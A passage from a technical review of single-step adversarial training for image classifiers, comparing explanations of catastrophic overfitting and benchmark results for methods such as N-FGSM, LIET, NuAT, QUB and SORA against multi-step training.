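3. If it is more than 8 points lower, replace the training weights with the averaged weights.
4. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and stop after five resets.

The threshold comes from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, validation accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value. At the start of every collapse, it fell at least 9.6 points.

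Pan used this rule with a more elaborate single-step method, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, while none of four collapsed with the rule. But only one of the four runs with the rule needed a reset, so the comparison alone is weak evidence for the rule.

A more convincing test used two runs that were identical for 18 epochs. With a threshold of 8 points, the weights were reset at the first sign of trouble and training recovered. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later and the network ended up collapsed. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, regardless of any measurement, also saved this run.

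Resets do not fix plain FGSM training, even though the averaged weights stayed robust during the collapse that Pan tracked. The average stays robust at first because it lags behind the current weights, but plain FGSM training keeps pushing the weights in the same direction, and eventually the average moves that way too. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. With the limit, the final model was only about as robust as the averaged model from plain FGSM without resets.

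This failure matters for explaining Li and colleagues' changes, because those changes made plain FGSM training stable. The flat training loss helps to explain why a collapsed network doesn't recover, but not why plain FGSM training keeps moving towards collapse. Self-fitting could be the cause if detecting the signal in the perturbation lowers the training loss even slightly.

### Fixed masks

These studies did not test their explanations on networks with Li and colleagues' changes, so we have to infer from the published accuracies how well each explanation fits.

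With 30% of the pixels masked, new masks prevented the collapse but fixed masks did not, a difference that perturbation length cannot explain.

Self-fitting may explain this difference. Masked pixels carry none of the signal if they aren't perturbed. Using a new mask each time also changes which part of the signal is missing. A fixed mask leaves a more consistent pattern for the network to learn, so it would need to cover more pixels. The wide network's need for 70% masks is also consistent with self-fitting, because a larger network might detect a weaker signal. In He and colleagues' experiments, the wide network collapsed at epoch 15 and the ResNet-18 at epoch 23.

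But He and colleagues also argue that a better starting point cannot prevent self-fitting at large budgets without regularization. FGSM-Mask prevented the collapse at 16/255, so masking must do more than change the starting point. It may, for example, remove part of the signal or act as data augmentation.

Patterns shared by a whole class don't explain the difference between fixed and new masks, because the network could learn such patterns with either. Each image has its own mask, so with 30% masking, about 70% of the images in a class show any given pixel.

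Gradient concentration does not clearly explain why masking works. Removing a random 30% of the gradient's entries shrinks both ‖g‖₁² and ‖g‖₂² and lowers PR₁ by about 30%. The number of pixels that move falls by the same share, so the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation stays about the same. Masking could still change the gradients indirectly, by changing what the network learns.

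### Stride 2 at the larger budget

Under almost every explanation, collapses should be more common at 16/255, because the linear approximation is less accurate and the perturbation carries a stronger signal. The failure of stride 2 at this budget therefore does little to show which explanation is right. A more useful question is why stride 2 failed there while Softplus and the first-layer penalty did not.

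A likely reason is that stride 2 doesn't limit how strongly a filter can respond to the perturbation. It applies each filter at only a quarter as many positions, which may make a weak signal harder to detect. At 16/255, one strong filter might still pick up enough of the signal. In He and colleagues' terms, a single channel could dominate the stride-2 network just as it does the original. The first-layer penalty acts directly on the filter's response, and Softplus makes a sharp response harder to produce.

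Gradient concentration doesn't explain the success of stride 2 at 8/255. With a 3×3 kernel at stride 2, a quarter of the pixels contribute to one output position, half to two and a quarter to four. If these contributions are independent and equally large on average, the typical gradient sizes are in the ratio 1 : √2 : 2. This unevenness would lower PR₁ by about 6%, so stride 2 would concentrate the gradient slightly. Training could outweigh such a small effect, but checking this would require measuring the gradients.

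### Smoother activations and the first-layer penalty

The curvature explanation fits Softplus best, since training was steadier with smaller values of α, which lower the function's peak curvature.

Self-fitting leads to the same expectation for a different reason. With ReLU, a channel can output zero on a clean image and become active when the perturbation is added. A Softplus network with a small α needs larger weights to make such a sharp distinction. Weight decay could then discourage that distinction, which the training loss, in Pan's account, fails to do. The gradient concentration and backdoor accounts give no specific reason why smoothness would help.

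The self-fitting explanation accounts particularly well for the first-layer penalty. By limiting the first layer's response to the perturbation, the penalty could stop a single channel from becoming dominant, as one did in He and colleagues' collapsed networks. The distortion that Lin and colleagues found in early layers is also consistent with this explanation.

Pan's measurements may not conflict with this, although most of the change in the weights during a collapse occurred in late layers. Eight large convolutions in the last two of the network's four stages accounted for 58% of the total squared change, but these two stages contain about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights. The first convolution has only 1,728 of about 11 million weights, so a large change there would barely affect the total.

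Pan also took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and reset them to their values from before the collapse. This raised validation accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage was therefore already spread across much of the network. It could still have started in the first layer and spread as later layers adapted.

### Missing measurements

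Li and colleagues tracked robust accuracy for their modified networks and the size of the input gradient for plain FGSM. They did not report the measurements that would separate these explanations. The most useful ones would be:

- **Gradient alignment.** If all four changes keep it high, they probably all prevent the loss from becoming too curved. If masking works despite low alignment, it must have a different effect.
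- **Random-label accuracy.** The stable networks should match the random label less than 10% of the time. In the stride-2 network at 16/255, a rise before the collapse would suggest that self-fitting causes it, while a rise only afterwards would suggest a consequence.
- **First-layer channels.** Removing the most variable channel from the collapsed stride-2 network would show whether it relies on a single channel as the original network does.
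- **Participation ratio.** If it falls just as far in networks that remain stable, gradient concentration cannot be enough to cause a collapse.
- **Training and averaged weights.** Pan's straight-line test would show whether the changes make the training loss rise in the direction of collapse, or whether the weights simply never move that way.

Li and colleagues released their code and trained models, so the first four measurements could start with those models. Showing what happens before a collapse would require new training runs with weights saved every 100 batches or so, because the whole collapse can happen within a single epoch.

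## Comparison with multi-step training under common rules

Papers on single-step training often say its results are comparable to those of multi-step training. This is hard to check across papers, because the network, the training schedule and the choice of checkpoint can each change robust accuracy by several points. Some earlier work held these fixed. In 2023, for example, Jia and colleagues compared starting noises and data augmentations in one set-up. *FastAT Benchmark*, from April 2026, compares whole training methods under common rules.

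### The rules of the benchmark

The benchmark covers 19 fast methods and two versions of multi-step training, all rewritten in one codebase. The rules are:

- Every method trains the same network: a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.
- Training lasts 100 epochs, with a learning rate that rises to 0.1 and then falls, and label smoothing of 0.4.
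- No method may use extra or synthetic images.
- Each method trains three times, with different random seeds.
- The trainer holds back 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them.

None of Li and colleagues' four changes is on the list, so the benchmark provides context but doesn't replicate their results. Two of them, the larger stride and the smooth activation function, would break the first rule. A fair test of those two would have to train the modified network with the multi-step method too.

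Pan, who built the benchmark with Xin Yao, also co-developed two of the methods in it, LIET and FGSM-UAP. The code and training curves are public, and Mehouachi and Jabari have used the code to test their own method.

### Two multi-step references

These are the results for some of the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
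| Multi-step, with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s |
| Multi-step, without weight averaging | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
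| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |

Of the 19 fast methods, 15 have higher AutoAttack accuracy than multi-step training without weight averaging, one of them by only 0.01 points. But none of the 19 beats multi-step training with weight averaging.

Weight averaging adds 6.2 points to the multi-step result and only 1% to its training time. According to the benchmark paper, every method uses averaging, yet its table lists multi-step training both with and without it. Since the fast methods used averaging, the row with averaging is the fair reference. The result without averaging is also unusually low compared with the 48.2% that multi-step training scored in Li and colleagues' set-up and the 48.3% that You and Lee (2025) report for a ResNet-18 in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*.

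NuAT is 0.4 points behind the fair reference and takes 42% as long. LIET is 0.5 points behind and takes 37% as long. These gaps are very small but probably real, since they are about three to four times their standard errors. N-FGSM, which has no extra loss term, is 2.7 points behind and takes 28% as long. GradAlign takes 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM here, which is consistent with the threefold slowdown other groups measured but not with the factor of 1.4 from Li and colleagues.

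The choice of attack affects the comparison as much as the choice of reference. Under PGD-50, seven of the fast methods score higher than the reference, multi-step training with averaging, and LIET leads it by 1.8 points. Under AutoAttack, LIET's accuracy is 6.0 points lower than under PGD-50 and the reference's is 3.7 points lower, so LIET falls behind. A paper that reported only PGD results could therefore conclude that single-step training had overtaken multi-step training.

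### How NuAT and LIET work

NuAT compares the network's outputs on the clean and adversarial versions of a whole batch. It puts the differences in a matrix, with one row per image and one column per class, and adds the matrix's nuclear norm to the loss. This norm is the sum of the singular values. Take two images and two classes. If the attack shifts both outputs by (3, 0), the only nonzero singular value is √18, so the norm is 4.2. If it shifts one by (3, 0) and the other by (0, 3), both singular values are 3 and the norm is 6. The sum of squared differences is 18 in both cases, so NuAT penalizes shifts in different directions more heavily than shifts in a shared one. (Pan describes the effect the other way round.)

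LIET tries to remove the information about the correct label that single-step perturbations carry, which He and colleagues blame for self-fitting. It also has a consistency term, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs at the starting point of the attack and at the finished adversarial example. According to Mehouachi and Jabari, the strongest single-step methods in the benchmark all start the attack from a point other than the clean image and use a consistency term.

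The multi-step reference has no consistency term, so even the row with averaging may understate how well multi-step training can do. TRADES, a multi-step method that aligns the outputs on clean and attacked images, scored 50.2% under AutoAttack in You and Lee's experiments, 1.8 points more than ordinary PGD-10 training. But in *SORA* both scored about 46.4%, so the extra term doesn't always help.

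### Placing the 2022 result

Li and colleagues reached 46.4% AutoAttack accuracy with stride 2 and Softplus. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the benchmark's table, where it would fall between GradAlign and multi-step training without averaging. Li and colleagues used a different network and schedule, applied neither label smoothing nor weight averaging, and evaluated the last checkpoint instead of the best one.

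The same methods score very differently under different protocols. This table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in four studies:

| Training | *FastAT Benchmark* | You and Lee | *SORA* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step (best reference with plain PGD) | 50.5% | 48.3% | 46.5% | 48.2% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 45.2% | 44.0% | not tested |
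| Random-start FGSM | 43.1% | 43.3% | 14.2% | 41.0% |

GradAlign scores 4.0 points higher in the benchmark than in the 2022 study, and multi-step training scores 2.3 points higher. If the benchmark's protocol raised stride 2 with Softplus by 2.3 to 4.0 points, it would score between 48.7% and 50.4%. The lower figure is close to GradAlign's score and the higher one matches the multi-step reference, so only a new training run could show where the combination ranks.

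Gaps to multi-step training within a study are somewhat more stable than absolute scores. N-FGSM trails multi-step training by 2.5 to 3.2 points in all three studies that tested it, although its score varies by nearly four points. GradAlign's gap varies more, from 2.5 to 4.2 points.

### Checkpoint selection

Plain FGSM has 37.3% AutoAttack accuracy in the benchmark but 0.0% on the same type of network in *SORA*. It is still unstable under the benchmark's rules, since all three of Pan's plain FGSM runs collapsed under the same protocol. The published score does not reflect the collapse because the averaged weights stay robust for a while afterward, and the selection rule keeps the best checkpoint from before that robustness disappears.

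The rescued network has had little useful training, which explains its clean accuracy of only 69.2%. Early stopping had the same drawback in Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM run.

The instability is easy to miss in the benchmark's table. Plain FGSM's standard deviation under AutoAttack is 0.30 points, about half of GradAlign's. Yet Pan found that 11 of the 63 runs in the benchmark's published CIFAR-10 curves had collapsed. The rule also hid collapses in Mehouachi and Jabari's tests. One of their FGSM runs with a noisy start and a consistency term collapsed at epoch 37, but the rule selected the checkpoint from epoch 33, which scored 39.2% under AutoAttack. The published CIFAR-100 score of their adaptive-norm method, 24.3%, also comes from before a collapse.

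Selecting a checkpoint is a legitimate part of training, and someone who needs one robust model may not care what happens after that checkpoint. But Li and colleagues asked whether training stays stable to the end, which a selected checkpoint's robustness doesn't show.

The rule can also select a broken model. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% until training ended, but the final model had only 7.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on the test images. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred validation images before accepting a model might catch some of these failures. It could still miss cases where the network became robust only on the validation images, which is how Pan explains this run.

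### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The benchmark repeats the comparison on two harder datasets:

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, with averaging | 57.6% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 48.1% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |
| LIET | 50.5% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 44.8% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.6% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 47.9% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
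| GradAlign | 54.6% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 45.4% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| N-FGSM | 53.2% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 47.5% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| Multi-step, without averaging | 59.1% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 51.4% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| Plain FGSM | 39.5% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 40.0% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| NuAT | 52.6% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 26.6% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |

LIET is as robust as multi-step training with averaging on Tiny-ImageNet and nearly as robust on CIFAR-100. However, its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.1 points lower on CIFAR-100.

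FGSM-PGI has a better balance between performance and training time. It starts each attack from the perturbation it computed for the same image in earlier epochs. On Tiny-ImageNet it is within 0.2 points of the reference on both measures and takes 39% of the time (11,200 seconds against 28,573). But storing a perturbation for every image raises memory use to 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for multi-step training.

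NuAT, the benchmark's best fast method on CIFAR-10, fails on both datasets. Pan traced a similar failure to the strength of the nuclear-norm term. In a method with the same kind of term, a weight of 4.0 worked on CIFAR-10 but gave 11.2% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100, where a weight of 1.25 gave 27.2%.

GradAlign is faster than multi-step training on smaller images but slower on the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet, where it takes 35,944 seconds. It is also 1.9 points less robust there.

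### Newer single-step methods

Pan's method, which resets the weights to their average when robustness drops, reached 50.45 ± 0.20% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over four runs. This is about the same as the multi-step reference's 50.49% and took about half the training time, but average clean accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The method scored 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, which is 0.25 and 0.70 points higher than the multi-step reference.

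These leads come from the underlying single-step method, which penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and adversarial images in two ways. The resets can't explain them, because none occurred in the final runs on the two harder datasets. Pan adjusted the strengths of the penalties for each dataset and lists AutoAttack scores for more than ten settings on CIFAR-100. Picking the best of many settings can easily produce a lead of 0.25 points. The lead on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to dismiss, but the multi-step reference had neither the penalties nor the tuning.

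The adaptive-norm attack from Mehouachi and Jabari scored 46.77 ± 0.14% on CIFAR-10 under the benchmark's rules, and 49.62 ± 0.18% with a noisy start and a consistency term. Most of this increase seems to come from the two additions, because ordinary FGSM steps with the same additions gave 49.34% in the two runs that did not collapse. The adaptive step avoided the collapse and improved clean accuracy by about three points.

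#### QUB

You and Lee change the loss and leave the attack as it is. They replace the loss on the adversarial example with a quadratic upper bound (QUB) on it. With f for the network's outputs before they become probabilities, and Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) for the change that the attack causes, the bound is

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + Δ · ∇_f L(f(x)) + ¼‖Δ‖₂²

The factor ¼ comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the outputs, which is at most ½. The gradient ∇_f L is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it needs no extra backward pass.

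Suppose a two-class network outputs (2, 0) and the first class is correct, so the clean loss is 0.13. If the attack changes the outputs to (0, 2), the real loss is 2.13, while the bound is 2.60 in total, from terms of 0.13, 0.48 and 2.00. Training on the bound therefore penalizes large changes in the outputs more heavily than ordinary adversarial training does.

You and Lee trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with both losses. These are the AutoAttack results when the bound replaced the usual loss throughout training:

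| Training | Usual loss | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.3% | 38.5% |
| ELLE-A, a variant of ELLE | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| N-FGSM | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| GradAlign | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| PGD-10 | 48.3% | 49.9% |

The bound brings N-FGSM within 1.3 points of PGD-10 training with the usual loss. But it also improves PGD-10, so N-FGSM is 2.9 points behind when both use it, compared with 3.2 when neither does. As with weight averaging, most of the apparent progress towards PGD-10 disappears when PGD-10 gets the same improvement. FGSM-PGI is an exception in the first column, where it equals PGD-10 without the bound.

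#### SORA

*SORA* adjusts the size of the attack step to the curvature of the loss. It starts from random noise and computes the gradient g. After the step, it also computes the gradient g′ at the adversarial example, which costs almost nothing because the backward pass for updating the weights only has to continue to the pixels. The ratio

sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the start. If the loss is linear, the gradient doesn't change and the ratio is 1. The trainer keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets the largest step for the next batch to

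α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*. At ε = 8/255, a ratio of 0.5 gives α* = 10.2/255, and any ratio above 0.68 gives the maximum α* of 16/255. On CIFAR-10 the method used this maximum for almost all of training, so the adaptation had little effect.

The ResNet-18 results reflect this. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255. PathMNIST, in the last column, contains microscope images of tissue.

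| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 21.8% | 9.2% |
| SORA | 44.0% | 21.7% | 38.9% |
| PGD with two steps | 42.2% | 20.7% | 42.4% |
| PGD-10 | 46.5% | 22.9% | 48.4% |

On the CIFAR datasets, SORA and N-FGSM are equally robust, and PGD-10 leads both by 1 to 2.5 points. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM nearly fails and SORA trails PGD-10 by 9.5 points. Adding one attack step does better than SORA there but requires a third forward and backward pass per batch. Results on CIFAR-10 evidently do not reliably predict whether a single-step method will be close to multi-step training on other kinds of images.

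The PathMNIST results also indirectly test the idea behind the larger stride. After plain FGSM training, a ViT-Small, which cuts images into non-overlapping patches, kept 21.9% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, it had 82.4% accuracy under FGSM but 8.2% under PGD-10, so the patches did not protect it. These experiments did not include a convolutional network with a larger stride, but the result is a reason to test one on data other than CIFAR.

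### Variation between training runs

An average over three runs can hide a complete failure in one of them. ELLE, which penalizes departures from local linearity with less computation than GradAlign, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack in the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If the two better runs scored about the same, they reached about 47% and the third about 3%. The same calculation for PGD-10, where the average was 50.74% and the standard deviation 3.46 points, puts the failed run at about 47%, only 6 points below the other two. A selection rule based on PGD-10 was therefore unlikely to reject it.

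The failures also depend on the set-up. In *SORA*, ELLE was stable on a ResNet-18, with 40.3 ± 0.1%, while NuAT averaged 18.6% with a standard deviation of 19.2 points. On wider networks, ELLE's penalty sometimes grew too large for the computer to represent, which ruined the training.

With few runs, even a perfect record is weak evidence of stability. Suppose a method collapses with probability p in each independent run. The chance of seeing no collapse in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest collapse rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

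p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a collapse | Highest compatible collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Pan reports 53% for the four CIFAR-10 runs with resets, and notes that validation accuracy in healthy runs never dropped by nearly as much as it did at the start of every collapse. A run that never comes close to such a drop is better evidence than one that only finishes without collapsing.

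Li and colleagues evaluated each network more than once but do not mention repeating the training, so the row for a single run applies to each of their results individually.

In related experiments in the same study, none of the seven networks trained with stride 2 at 8/255 collapsed. Three of them, covering two architectures and two datasets, had no other change, while four combined stride 2 with other changes. If all seven had the same underlying collapse rate, it could be at most 35%, but the four combinations had other protection as well. The three networks with stride 2 alone allow a rate of up to 63%.

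Showing that training with one of the changes collapses in fewer than 10% of runs would require 29 runs without a collapse. Li and colleagues measured 40 seconds per epoch for plain FGSM. At that speed, 29 runs of 110 epochs would take about 35 hours on their hardware.
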